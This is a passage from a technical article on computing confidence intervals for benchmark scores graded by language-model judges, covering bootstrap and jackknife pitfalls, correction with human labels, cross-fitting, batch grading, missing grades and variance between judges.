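The excess is larger in paired comparisons, where much of the variation between items cancels out but the noise does not. In the earlier paired example with five grades per response, the nested bootstrap raises the standard error from 0.0180 to 0.0191, or 6%. The excess can be substantial when the noise in single results is much larger than the variation between items. For pairs of models on MATH500, Wang found that the standard error from sampling questions was roughly half the one from repeated answers. At that ratio, a nested interval with five answers per question would be 16% too wide.

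Zhou and colleagues use the nested bootstrap knowingly. They derive the same excess and find that it widens their intervals by 0.3% to 4.8% in simulations with 99 problems and five runs each. Coverage of the rate for such problems, for nominal 95% intervals, was:

| Data modelled on | Resample whole problems | Resample problems, then runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.5% | 94.9% |
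| Qwen-Turbo | 94.8% | 95.2% |

With 1,000 simulated data sets, each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so both methods did well. Zhou and colleagues explain that percentile intervals are slightly too narrow with only 99 problems, and that the double counting roughly offsets this.

Simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) show a larger difference. Anglin studied how accurately a classifier labels texts when each person in the sample wrote several of them. The people correspond to benchmark items, and their texts to grades. The classifier was right 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people and compared the cluster bootstrap, which keeps all of a chosen person's texts, with the hierarchical bootstrap. The preferred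 version of each also added an imaginary person with one correct and one incorrect label, to prevent very narrow intervals in small samples.

With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the cluster bootstrap's interval contained the true accuracy in 91.7% of samples and the hierarchical bootstrap's in 94.7%. With about three texts each, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95%, and the hierarchical bootstrap's was consistently above that. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap for a few texts per person and the hierarchical bootstrap for a moderate number.

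This advice should not carry over to a benchmark with hundreds of items, because the hierarchical version's advantage seems to come from two errors that happen to cancel. With 20 people, a cluster bootstrap interval should be about 9.6% wider, to correct the factor (n − 1)/n and to replace 1.96 with 2.09, the multiplier for so few units. Double counting widens the interval by about 9.7% when each person has 30 texts, but by 22%, which is too much, when each has three. A benchmark of 400 items needs a correction of only about 0.4%, so there is almost no error for double counting to offset. For a benchmark of 20 items, it is better to use the larger multiplier directly, since that correction does not depend on the number of grades per item.

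### Evidence from judged benchmarks

No published study appears to have had a language-model judge regrade items in each replicate and then checked how often the resulting intervals contain the true rate, so the case against redrawing a judge's grades is based on the algebra. The closest test of the jackknife formula is the imputation study by Robbins and colleagues, in which a 25-group jackknife with one new draw per replicate produced intervals that contained the true value every time.

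Recent studies of judges resample results they have already collected. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) corrects judged scores with human labels and bootstraps the test items and the human-labelled items separately. When comparing two models, Fiedler keeps both models' results on an item together. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) resamples whole prompts 5,000 times, keeping each prompt's four candidate responses together. Ayyagari's analysis is closer to redrawing because each replicate can pick a different verdict for the same prompt, but it picks only from the ten stored verdicts. The analysis also doesn't test coverage.

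Redrawing labels is useful when the target depends on the true labels rather than the judge's. In *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026) study regressions in which an explanatory variable is a machine-made label, such as whether a job allows remote work in a regression of wages. They cite earlier work finding that even error rates below 1% can substantially bias the estimated coefficients. Resampling the stored labels cannot reproduce this bias, because every replicate uses those labels both as the truth and as the explanatory variable.

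Their method generates a pair of labels for each observation in every replicate, without rerunning the classifier. One label stands for the truth and the other for the classifier's output, and they disagree at error rates measured on a separate sample with known labels. A simpler version treats the stored labels as the truth and corrupts them at the measured rates, which gets the variance right but generally not the bias. A developer who uses harm grades to explain something else, such as user complaints, may need a method of this kind. An estimate of the rate at which a fixed judge marks responses harmful has no such bias to reproduce.

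### How to spot the error and fix it

The clearest warning sign is a jackknife standard error that grows with the number of groups. With stored grades, its expected value stays the same:

| Groups | Stored grades | One new grade per item in each replicate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0200 | 0.0374 |
| 20 | 0.0200 | 0.0515 |
| 50 | 0.0200 | 0.0800 |
| 100 | 0.0200 | 0.1125 |
| 400 | 0.0200 | 0.2239 |

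Another sign is a large gap between the jackknife and bootstrap standard errors. Some difference is normal, because a twenty-group jackknife standard error typically varies by about 16% depending on the sample and how the items are grouped. The ratio of 2.6 in the example is far outside that range. For independent items with grades between 0 and 1, the true standard error of the average cannot exceed 0.5/√n, which is 0.025 for 400 items. An estimate much larger than that means something is wrong, unless the benchmark contains groups of related prompts.

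The best repair is to save the grades and reuse them. Fixing the judge's random seed has the same effect if each item keeps its own seed and that seed always produces the same grade. Changing the seed between replicates brings the problem back. Even with a fixed seed, server effects can change some grades, and a jackknife magnifies small amounts of noise. The steadiest judge in the main study by Weng and colleagues had an ω² of 0.0035. With that value and the same 20% harm rate, a redrawn delete-one jackknife would give a standard error of 0.062, which is still three times too large.

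The result is harder to interpret if the provider answers some repeated requests from a cache. Some of the "new" grades are then stored ones, and the standard error falls somewhere between the two columns of the table. Ayyagari's judges changed some verdicts, so not every repeat came from a cache, though some may have. As Ayyagari suggests, adding a meaningless unique string to each request would prevent the reuse of stored grades, but this is only useful when the aim is to measure judge noise.

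An analyst who has already redrawn the grades in each replicate can subtract the noise this added. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (Wager, Hastie and Efron, 2013) does this for a similar problem in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a bootstrap sample of the training data. The paper's jackknife measures how much the forest depends on each training example by averaging only the trees that did not use it. With a limited number of trees, these averages are noisy, and the noise inflates the jackknife's estimate of the uncertainty from the training data. In one example, which averaged 500 polynomial regressions instead of trees, the uncorrected variance estimate was about twice as large as it should have been.

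Their correction subtracts about 1.72 × (number of training examples/number of trees) times the variance among single trees. With it, the number of trees needed grows in proportion to n, the number of training examples, rather than n^1.5. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (2022) reports that software for random forests already includes a correction of this type for a related method, the infinitesimal jackknife.

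For a judged benchmark, the analyst would subtract (G − 1)ω̂²/(nm) from the redrawn jackknife variance and add back ω̂²/(nM), the noise in a published score with M grades per item. In the twenty-group example, this gives the correct variance on average, 0.00265 − 0.002375 + 0.000125 = 0.0004. But with twenty groups, the redrawn jackknife variance typically varies by about a third of its value, or 0.0009, more than twice the variance the analyst wants to estimate. Even with a perfect estimate of ω², the corrected variance would be negative about 35% of the time. With the delete-one jackknife, it would be negative almost half the time.

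Subtraction is much more reliable when the noise is small compared with the rest, as it is with several stored grades per item. The analyst can estimate the between-item variance as

τ̂² = s² − ω̂²/m,

where s² is the variance of the item averages. For the 400-item example with five grades, the expected value is 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11. Wang shows that leaving out this subtraction can matter a great deal when comparing models. With five answers per question on MATH500, the estimated between-question variance of the paired difference was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. More questions do not remove the error, because every question contributes the same kind of bias.

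The estimate of ω² should come from disagreements within items rather than from the spread of a few total scores. Wang illustrates this with 100 questions that a model answers correctly half the time, each run five times. Both methods estimate the same noise variance, but the estimate from the five total scores has about 500 times the variance of the estimate from disagreements within items.

With both estimates, the analyst can calculate the standard error for any number M of grades per item as √[(τ̂² + ω̂²/M)/n]. A developer who has stored five grades per item can therefore find the standard error of a score based on one grade per item, 0.0200 in the example, without redrawing any grades.

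## Scores in which one item's result depends on the others

Stored grades are enough only when each item's result depends on that item alone. Some scores include a step that uses many items at once, such as a correction estimated from human labels, a fitted cut-off, a ranking, or a missing grade filled in from other items. The survey rule applies to such a step. Each bootstrap or jackknife replicate must repeat it because a different sample would have changed its result.

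If the repeated step is a calculation on grades the judge has already given, each replicate has to redo the calculation but doesn't need new grades. The judge has to grade again only if a different sample would have changed what it reads or what its developers trained it on, because its grades would then have been different.

### Correcting the score with human labels

The intervals so far cover the rate at which the judge marks responses harmful. To estimate the rate at which people would do so, a developer needs human labels for some responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for screening tests in 1978. It requires the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of truly harmful responses that it marks harmful, and its specificity q₀, the share of truly safe responses that it marks safe. If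 θ is the true harm rate, the judged rate is on average

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

where the second term is the false alarms. Solving for θ and putting in estimates gives

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge marks 20% of the 400 items harmful. People have also labelled 150 other responses, 100 safe and 50 harmful. The judge marks 90 of the safe ones safe and 40 of the harmful ones harmful, so its specificity is 0.90 and its sensitivity is 0.80. The corrected rate is 0.10/0.70, or 14.3%. The judge flagged 80 of the 400 items, of which about 34 were probably false alarms, and it probably missed about 11 harmful ones.

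All three estimated shares are uncertain. With m₀ safe and m₁ harmful labelled cases, Lee and colleagues give

variance of θ̂ = [p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)² q̂₀(1 − q̂₀)/m₀ + θ̂² q̂₁(1 − q̂₁)/m₁] / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)².

In the example, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00040, 0.00066 and 0.00007. Dividing their sum by 0.70² gives 0.0023, so the standard error is 0.048 and the 95% interval is 14.3% ± 9.4 percentage points. An analyst who treats the sensitivity and specificity as known keeps only the first term and gets a standard error of 0.029. The resulting 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 76% of the time. Even grading an unlimited number of unlabelled responses would reduce the standard error only from 0.048 to 0.039.

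The bootstrap version takes three steps:

1. Draw 400 of the 400 unlabelled items with replacement, keeping their stored grades.
2. Draw 100 of the labelled safe cases and 50 of the labelled harmful ones with replacement, keeping each case's label and stored grade.
3. Recompute the specificity, the sensitivity and the corrected rate.

If the labelled set was a random sample, with no fixed numbers of safe and harmful cases, step 2 should draw 150 cases from the whole set. Either way, each replicate refits the correction without redrawing any grades.

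For small labelled sets, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary cases to each count, which gives an interval of 3.9% to 23.5% here. They tested the method in simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, whatever its value.

### Using the same grading rule in both sets

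The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the labelled and unlabelled sets, so both sets must be graded with the same judge, prompt and way of combining grades. Suppose the judge flags each safe response with probability 0.1 and each harmful one with probability 0.8. A developer measures these rates with single grades but scores the benchmark by a majority of five. The majority vote flags 0.9% of safe responses and 94% of harmful ones, so if the true harm rate is 14.3%, the benchmark score is 14.2%. Applying the correction with the single-grade rates changes this nearly correct score to 6.0%.

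Averaging several grades doesn't cause this problem, because it leaves the expected score unchanged. Fiedler relied on this in a case study on general-knowledge questions. One of the two judges graded each test answer five times but each labelled answer only once. Fiedler averaged the five grades for each question before resampling the two sets. In the formula above, averaging changes only the first term, which becomes s²/n, where s² is the variance of the item averages.

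The judge's error rates may also differ between tested models. On biology questions, Fiedler estimated one judge's sensitivity and specificity from one model's answers and used them to correct the scores of two models. The other model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the corrected scores put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. Resampling cannot reveal this error, because every replicate relies on the same false assumption that the judge's error rates are equal for both models. The remedy is to label responses from both models.

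### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity:

θ̂ = average grade of the unlabelled items + average of (label − grade) over the labelled items.

Here the labelled responses must be a random sample from the same source as the unlabelled ones. The 150 labelled responses above are not, because a third of them are harmful. The judge missed 10 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones, so the average difference between its grades and the labels is zero and the estimate would stay at 20%.

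Suppose instead that people label 140 randomly chosen responses and find 20 harmful. The judge flags 16 of these 20 and 12 of the 120 safe ones. The average difference is (4 − 12)/140, or −5.7 points, which brings the estimate to 14.3%. These are the standard errors from the same 140 labels:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.030 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.048 |
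| Prediction-powered inference | 0.035 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.025 |

The judge is too inaccurate for either basic correction to improve on the human labels alone. Tuning multiplies both averages of the judge's grades by a weight λ between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores the judge and 1 gives the basic method. The best weight here is about 0.40. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, but this judge's is 0.375. Lee and colleagues' method is still useful when the share of harmful responses in the labelled set differs from the share in the benchmark.

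*A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (Zrnic, 2024) gives a resampling version in which each replicate redraws the labelled and unlabelled items separately, with their stored predictions, and recomputes the estimate. Zrnic chooses λ in a preliminary bootstrap, then keeps it fixed. This exception to the rule about repeating fitted steps works because λ multiplies the difference between two averages with the same expected value, so a small error in λ hardly changes the estimate. By contrast, an error of 0.01 in the specificity changes the corrected rate by more than a percentage point.

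Without the correction, intervals can consistently miss the true value. When Zrnic treated predictions as real data to estimate two correlations in US census records, none of the nominal 90% intervals from 100 random splits contained the true value. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) likewise reports that intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value in every application tested.

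The choice of which responses people label also affects the estimates of the judge's accuracy. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) checks a safety judge against 185 human-labelled responses, with unsafe outcomes deliberately over-represented. This is a sensible way to find enough harmful cases, but if the judge's own verdicts determine which responses people label, the raw sensitivity and specificity will be wrong. In the example, labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses would give an apparent sensitivity of 0.94, a specificity of 0.69 and a corrected harm rate of −17%. The developer should instead estimate the share of truly harmful responses among the flagged (57%) and the unflagged (3.6%) and weight them by 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 14.3% again.

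### A judge tuned on the items it scores

A judge may also depend on the sample because developers used some of the same items to set it up. In the mildest case, they used them to choose a cut-off. Suppose the judge gives each response a severity score from 0 to 100. People label 100 randomly chosen responses, and the developer sets the cut-off so that the judge flags as many of them as the people did. At that cut-off, the judge flags 20% of the 400 benchmark responses. It disagrees with the people on 10 of the labelled responses, five in each direction.

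Each replicate should resample both sets, find the new cut-off and apply it to the stored severity scores, so the judge doesn't need to grade anything again. Moving the cut-off changes the flagged share by about the same amount in both sets, so the method is nearly equivalent to basic prediction-powered inference. The variance is about 0.16/400 + 0.10/100 = 0.0014, which gives a standard error of 0.037. Keeping the original cut-off in every replicate would give a standard error of 0.020, just over half as large.

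Changing the examples in the judge's prompt changes the grades. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt included already graded answers as demonstrations of how to grade. The study drew five separate sets of examples from training questions to compare their effects. If a developer takes the examples from the benchmark itself, a replicate that leaves them out needs other examples and new grades for all its items. If the developer fine-tuned the judge on the benchmark, each replicate also requires retraining the judge.

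With 400 unlabelled and 140 labelled responses, a thousand such replicates would need 540,000 judge calls, and a jackknife would again require many draws per item.

The developer can avoid these problems by sample splitting, which means taking the judge's examples from 100 items and scoring only the other 300. The judge is then fixed for those 300 items, so stored grades are enough. The smaller sample raises the standard error from 0.0200 to 0.0231 with one grade per item.

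Cross-fitting uses every item. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply it to predictors trained on the labelled data. For a judge with five versions, it works like this:

1. Divide the labelled responses into five parts.
2. Build five versions of the judge, each with examples or training data from four of the parts.
3. Have each version grade the part that it has not seen, and all the unlabelled responses.
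4. Average the five grades of each unlabelled response, and add the average difference between label and grade over the labelled responses.

This takes 5 × 400 + 140 = 2,140 calls. When Zrnic and Candès estimated Amazon deforestation from satellite images, cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than splitting the labelled data.

Withholding part of the labels matters because a judge could otherwise memorise them. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, point out that if a predictor reproduces every label it was fitted to, all the differences are zero and the correction disappears. They prove that cross-fitting keeps the estimate unbiased whatever algorithm produces the predictors. For an average, their variance estimate is

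variance of θ̂ = s²_U/N + s²_L/T,

where s²_U is the variance of the averaged grades over the N unlabelled responses, and s²_L is the variance of label minus held-out grade over the T labelled ones. The developer can compute both from stored grades. The formula requires that the fitted predictors settle down as the sample grows, though they may settle on inaccurate predictions. Chernozhukov and colleagues tested the approach by resampling a study of cash payments, with labels for 10% of the participants. Across fourteen outcomes, their 95% intervals contained the full-study result 94.7% of the time on average.

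Cross-fitting protects only the steps that developers repeat separately for each part. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns against preprocessing or tuning on the whole data set before dividing it. A developer who rewrites the grading prompt until it agrees with all 140 labels makes the same mistake, even if the examples come from the right parts.

### Grading against a pool

To save money, developers sometimes have a model grade many responses in one prompt, and a response's grade can then depend on the others in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small open models grade 2,000 items in random batches of 25, then regrouped the items and graded them again. The models changed 11–22% of their decisions on social-media comments that might be harmful and on short exam answers. That was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than when the items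 were renamed or the instruction was reworded. Four larger models changed 6–15% of their decisions.

Stored grades can still work here if the batches are random and the judge grades each batch separately. The batch is then the independent unit, so the analyst resamples whole batches with their stored grades. The 400-item benchmark has 16 batches of 25, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.13 instead of 1.96. If grades within a batch have a correlation of 0.02, the variance is 1 + 24 × 0.02 = 1.48 times as large, and the standard error with one grade per item rises from 0.0200 to 0.0243. Resampling single items with their stored grades would miss this increase, and resampling them into new batches would capture it only if the judge graded every new batch.

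Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time and avoiding most of the extra computation by having the server reuse its work on the shared instructions. Grading these items separately also keeps their scores from depending on other items. Asking about several criteria for the same response in one prompt doesn't create this dependence between items, though it can affect accuracy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that a small judge became more permissive when it assessed criteria in batches.

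A single reference example, like a batch, can make one item's grade depend on another. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the judge first scored a randomly chosen example from the same category, then saw that example and its score while grading the target. If the reference is another benchmark item, leaving it out means regrading the target. If each item instead gets its own random reference from a separate collection, the reference only adds randomness to that item's grade, and the replicates can reuse the stored grades.

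Each replicate can often recalculate rankings and ratings without new grades. If the judge scores each response alone and the developer reports the response's percentile in the pool, each replicate can recompute the percentiles from the stored scores. It can also refit ratings based on pairwise wins, using the stored results. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies many model leaderboards, the difference between two models' ratings is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other.

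Suppose a judge rates model A's response safer than model B's on 60 of 100 prompts, and B's safer on the other 40. The rating gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41. Each replicate draws 100 prompts with replacement, keeps their stored verdicts and refits the ratings. The standard deviation of the gap across replicates gives a standard error of about 0.20. With more than two models, each replicate keeps all the verdicts on a prompt together.

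New judge calls are necessary only when a replicate requires a comparison that the judge never made. This can happen in a tournament that chooses the next pair of models from their current ratings, because a different sample would have led to different pairings. Comparing every pair of models on every prompt avoids the problem. For ten models and 400 prompts, that takes 18,000 verdicts.

### Missing and unreadable grades

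A judge sometimes gives no usable grade. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 returned no verdict for 8 of 200 responses in a comparison of safety judges. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), software had to extract the verdict from the judge's plain-text reply of at most 200 tokens. The software may find no verdict in a reply that doesn't follow the requested format or breaks off early.

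Asking the judge to grade the same response again is not imputation, because the new grade does not depend on any other item. If the judge still gives no verdict, the developer can bound the effect of the missing grades by counting them all as safe, then all as harmful. Suppose 16 of the 400 grades are missing, the same 4% as for Claude Opus 5.5, and 77 of the other 384 are harmful. The score would be 19.3% if all the missing responses were safe and 23.3% if all were harmful. That range is about half as wide as the ordinary 95% interval.

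Filling each missing grade with a random grade from another item is the hot-deck imputation of the survey example. Each replicate must therefore copy grades again from its own items or shift the stored copies, and neither requires running the judge again. If grades are missing at random, the true standard error is 0.0208, while resampling the completed file gives 0.0200. With 40 missing grades, the true standard error is 0.0220, but resampling still gives 0.0200, and its nominal 95% interval has about 92.5% coverage.

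Random copying is no better than dropping the 16 items, which gives a standard error of 0.0204 under the same assumption. If the items are dropped, each replicate should resample all 400 items, including those with missing grades, and average the grades that are present. Imputation is worthwhile when another feature of an item, such as its hazard category, predicts both its grade and whether the grade is missing. However, if a judge tends to refuse to grade the most harmful material, both methods will underestimate the harm rate. Having people label those 16 responses would be a better use of time than a more elaborate imputation.

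### Language models as imputers

A developer might use a second language model to predict the missing grades, with similar graded items as examples. Each replicate would contain different examples, so this model would have to predict the missing grades again, but the original judge would not have to regrade the other items.

Asking the second model several times with the same examples is not a substitute, because the answers vary only through random token choice. They leave out the uncertainty about whether that model, with those examples, predicts well, which makes them improper imputations in Rubin's terms.

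Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, measured how well such imputations work. They took samples of 500 people from opinion surveys, deleted half of the answers to one question, and filled each gap five times. They then estimated how that question related to political ideology and combined the five results with Rubin's formula. Their main statistical comparison was predictive mean matching, which copies answers from people with similar predicted values and also draws the parameters of its prediction model at random. These are the results for 140 questions:

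| Method | Median error, random gaps | Median interval width, random gaps | Coverage, random gaps | Coverage, gaps related to ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.045 | 0.181 | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 10 examples | 0.036 | 0.197 | 90.7% | 83.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.035 | 0.194 | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| Predictive mean matching | 0.038 | 0.232 | 95.7% | 95.4% |

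With random gaps and 100 examples, the language model had a slightly smaller median error than predictive mean matching, but its intervals were 16% narrower and missed the true value about twice as often. Holtdirk and colleagues note that leaving out uncertainty about the imputation model can understate the variance in this way. Errors on particular survey topics may also have contributed to the misses.

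Repeated answers can even agree perfectly when the model lacks the information it needs. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) asked GPT-4o mini questions about short passages ten times each, with and without the passage. For 41 of 400 questions, the model was right with the passage but gave essentially the same wrong answer every time without it. For example, without a passage about American football, it answered that AFC stands for "Asian Football Confederation". Rubin's formula would add nothing for the missing information in such cases, because the answers don't vary.

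This also limits what repeated grading can do on a judged benchmark. One could treat each grade as an imputation of the missing human label, grade all 400 responses five times, and apply Rubin's formula. The textbook variance of each run is 0.0004 and the variance between runs is 0.000125, so the total is 0.0004 + 1.2 × 0.000125 = 0.00055. The resulting interval is 20% ± 4.6 percentage points, which still excludes the corrected rate of 14.3%. More runs would give a better estimate of how much the judge's grades vary, but they would not measure its average rate of false alarms.

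Some statistical models try to infer a judge's error rates from repeated grades without human labels. They usually assume that an item's grades are independent given its true label. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this assumption on 52,500 judgements by seven open models. On one set of items, ten grades carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent grades, because a judge that misgrades an item tends to repeat the error. With the standard model, the 95% interval for the false-acceptance rate missed the rate computed from human labels in all 42 settings. A version that allows for the correlation raised coverage to 90% on that set. Zhang and Martinez say that when a random sample of human labels is available and only the overall rate matters, corrections based on those labels need fewer assumptions.

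### What each replicate must repeat

| Step | What to recompute in each replicate | Call the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | Both error rates and the corrected score | No |
| Prediction-powered inference | Average grade, and average difference between label and grade | No |
| Cut-off fitted to labelled items | The cut-off, then the verdicts from stored severity scores | No |
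| Prompt examples or training data taken from the scored items | The judge and all its grades | Yes, unless the developer uses splitting or cross-fitting |
| Random batches graded in one prompt | The score, from whole batches with stored grades | No, unless the replicate forms new batches |
| Percentiles, or ratings from pairwise wins | The percentiles or ratings | Only for comparisons never made |
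| Missing grade copied from another item | The copying, or a shift of the stored copies | No |
| Missing grade predicted by a language model from other items | The examples and the missing grades | Only the model that fills the gaps |

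## Variation that comes from using a single judge

Using the same judge for all items also introduces a shared influence on their grades. The stricter the judge, the more likely every response is to get a 1. Unlike a fitted cut-off or a copied grade, this influence does not depend on which items are in the sample, so an analyst can repeat every step in every replicate and still not detect it.

Suppose a developer could reasonably choose from many judges for the 400-item benchmark. Their harm rates on the same responses average 20%, with a standard deviation σ_J of 3 percentage points, so one judge might easily report 17% and another 23%. If the interval should cover the 20% average, the choice of judge adds to the variance:

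variance of the score = (τ² + ω²/m)/n + σ_J².

The last term does not shrink with n, because one judge's leniency affects all n items. Resampling items estimates only the first term. With one grade per item, the results are:

| Items | Reported standard error | True standard error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 72% |
| 4,000 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 31% |
| 40,000 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 10% |

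Adding items narrows the interval but leaves it centred on the rate for this one judge. Having the same judge grade each item repeatedly has a similar effect. With five grades for each of 400 items, the reported standard error falls to 0.0173, but the true standard error falls only to 0.0346, and coverage drops to 67%.

### Why the grades cannot reveal leniency

Let b be the difference between this judge's harm rate and the average judge's. Each item average ȳᵢ and the score ȳ both contain b, so it cancels in the deviations ȳᵢ − ȳ used to compute the sample variance s². Every bootstrap or jackknife score also shifts by b, which leaves their spread unchanged. New grades from the same judge vary around values shifted by the same b.

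Nothing else in the grades distinguishes a strict judge from a tested model that is worse than average. If 23% of the grades are 1, for example, both explanations fit the data equally well.

Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that one judge with one grading prompt provides no variation between judges, so no statistic computed from its grades alone can isolate the judge's contribution. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims. It was clearly lenient, accepting 10.4% of absent claims and rejecting only 0.1% of present ones. Yet KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, was nearly the same for its verdicts (0.5223) as for error-free ones (0.5231).

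### Interviewers in surveys

Survey statisticians faced this problem with interviewers, who can influence all their respondents in the same direction. One remedy is interpenetrating samples, a method associated with Mahalanobis's *Recent experiments in statistical sampling in the Indian Statistical Institute* (1946). The statistician divides the sample at random and gives each part to a different interviewer or team. The parts differ only by chance, so differences between their results that are too large to be due to chance must come from the interviewers.

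Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and Max Bershad developed a general theory of such response errors in 1961. Biemer and Stokes (1984), in *An Improved Procedure for Estimating the Components of Response Variance*, use a model of this kind:

recorded answer = true value + interviewer's systematic error + other errors.

An interviewer's systematic error is the same for everyone they question. Biemer and Stokes explain that the usual variance formulas therefore make survey estimates look more reliable than they are. Measuring this effect requires at least two interviewers to share the work in some areas. Otherwise, a difference between two interviewers' results could be due to a difference between the areas where they work.

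Kasprzyk, in *Measurement error in household surveys*, separates this interviewer variance from simple response variance, the variation in one person's answers to a repeated question. On a judged benchmark, σ_J² corresponds to interviewer variance and the judge noise ω² to simple response variance.

Even a weak interviewer effect matters if each interviewer has many respondents. If answers collected by the same interviewer have a correlation of ρ, and each interviewer questions k people, the variance is larger by a factor of

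1 + (k − 1)ρ.

*The anchoring method*, an article from Statistics Canada, gives 35 interviews and a correlation of 0.03 as typical values, which together double the variance. In the 400-item example, the correlation between two grades is lower, at 0.0009/0.1609, or 0.0056. But one judge grades all 400 items, so the variance is multiplied by 1 + 399 × 0.0056, or about 3.2.

*The anchoring method* points out that the spread between first-stage units in a two-stage survey covers interviewer effects only if each interviewer works within a single unit. A judge that grades every item is like an interviewer who works in every county, so the argument that this spread covers all later sources of error does not help here. The article gives the example of a large US telephone survey on health, in which interviewer effects raised the variance of some state estimates at least tenfold. A review of more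 than 1,000 papers based on the survey found no sign that a substantial share had allowed for these effects.

Ernst and Wolter (1987), in *The Effects of Measurement Errors on Variance Estimation*, show how to adapt the jackknife by forming each group from the complete assignments of one or more interviewers, so that no interviewer's errors affect two groups. The spread between groups then includes the differences between interviewers.

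The developer could give each of ten judges 40 randomly chosen items from the benchmark. The average of one judge's grades has a variance of 0.16/40 + 0.0009 = 0.0049, and the average of all ten has a variance of 0.00049, which gives a standard error of 0.0221. A jackknife that leaves out one judge's items at a time estimates this variance correctly from the 400 stored grades. With a single judge, this jackknife is impossible because leaving out the judge's items leaves no data.

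### How much safety judges differ

Messing measured these differences on AILuminate. The study used 36 demonstration prompts and the responses of four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. After Messing dropped three refusals, 141 items remained. Three judges graded them under several wordings of the grading prompt, with repeated calls. These are the main shares of the variance of the average score:

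| Source | Share of variance | Does item resampling include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in the judges' overall leniency | 43.8% | No |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% | Yes |
| Judges differing on particular items | 16.7% | Yes |
| Judges reacting differently to the prompt wording | 12.4% | No |
| Repeated calls | under 0.5% | Yes |

The judges agreed on most items, about 94% of which were safe, and disagreed mainly about borderline ones. The three sources that involve the judge make up 73% of the variance. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the share from these sources stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single judge was responsible for its size.

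However, item resampling captures part of that 73%. A judge that is unusually strict about particular items spreads out the item averages, and s² includes that spread. Item resampling misses the leniency common to all items and how a judge's leniency changes with the wording of its prompt. Wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, so averaging several wordings from one judge would not have reduced the largest source of variance.

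In the safety application and another on political ideology, Messing found that naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones. If the corrected values are right, a nominal 95% interval would have covered the true value only about 44% to 64% of the time. For AILuminate, Messing projects that using three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with using one of each, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

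Messing also tested coverage on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of two models. Three judges scored every match under five prompt wordings, and the target was the average over all 15 combinations. Intervals from one judge and one wording covered that average reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. As in the 400-item example, more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

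MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark, paid Messing's salary for the work. Messing also contracts for MLCommons and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. The results are unfavourable to the benchmark, so these interests probably don't explain them. A greater weakness is that the estimate of how much judges differ comes from only three judges.

### Comparing two models with one judge

When one judge grades two models, any leniency it applies equally to both cancels out when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. But the judge may also give higher scores to a particular model, for example because of that model's style, and this bias remains in the difference.

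Suppose each judge's preference for or against a model has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, independently for each model. In the earlier paired comparison with one grade per response, the standard error was 0.0229. The judge's preferences add 0.02² to the variance for each of the two models, which raises the standard error to 0.0364. A nominal 95% interval based on 0.0229 therefore covers the difference between the models, averaged over judges, only 78% of the time.

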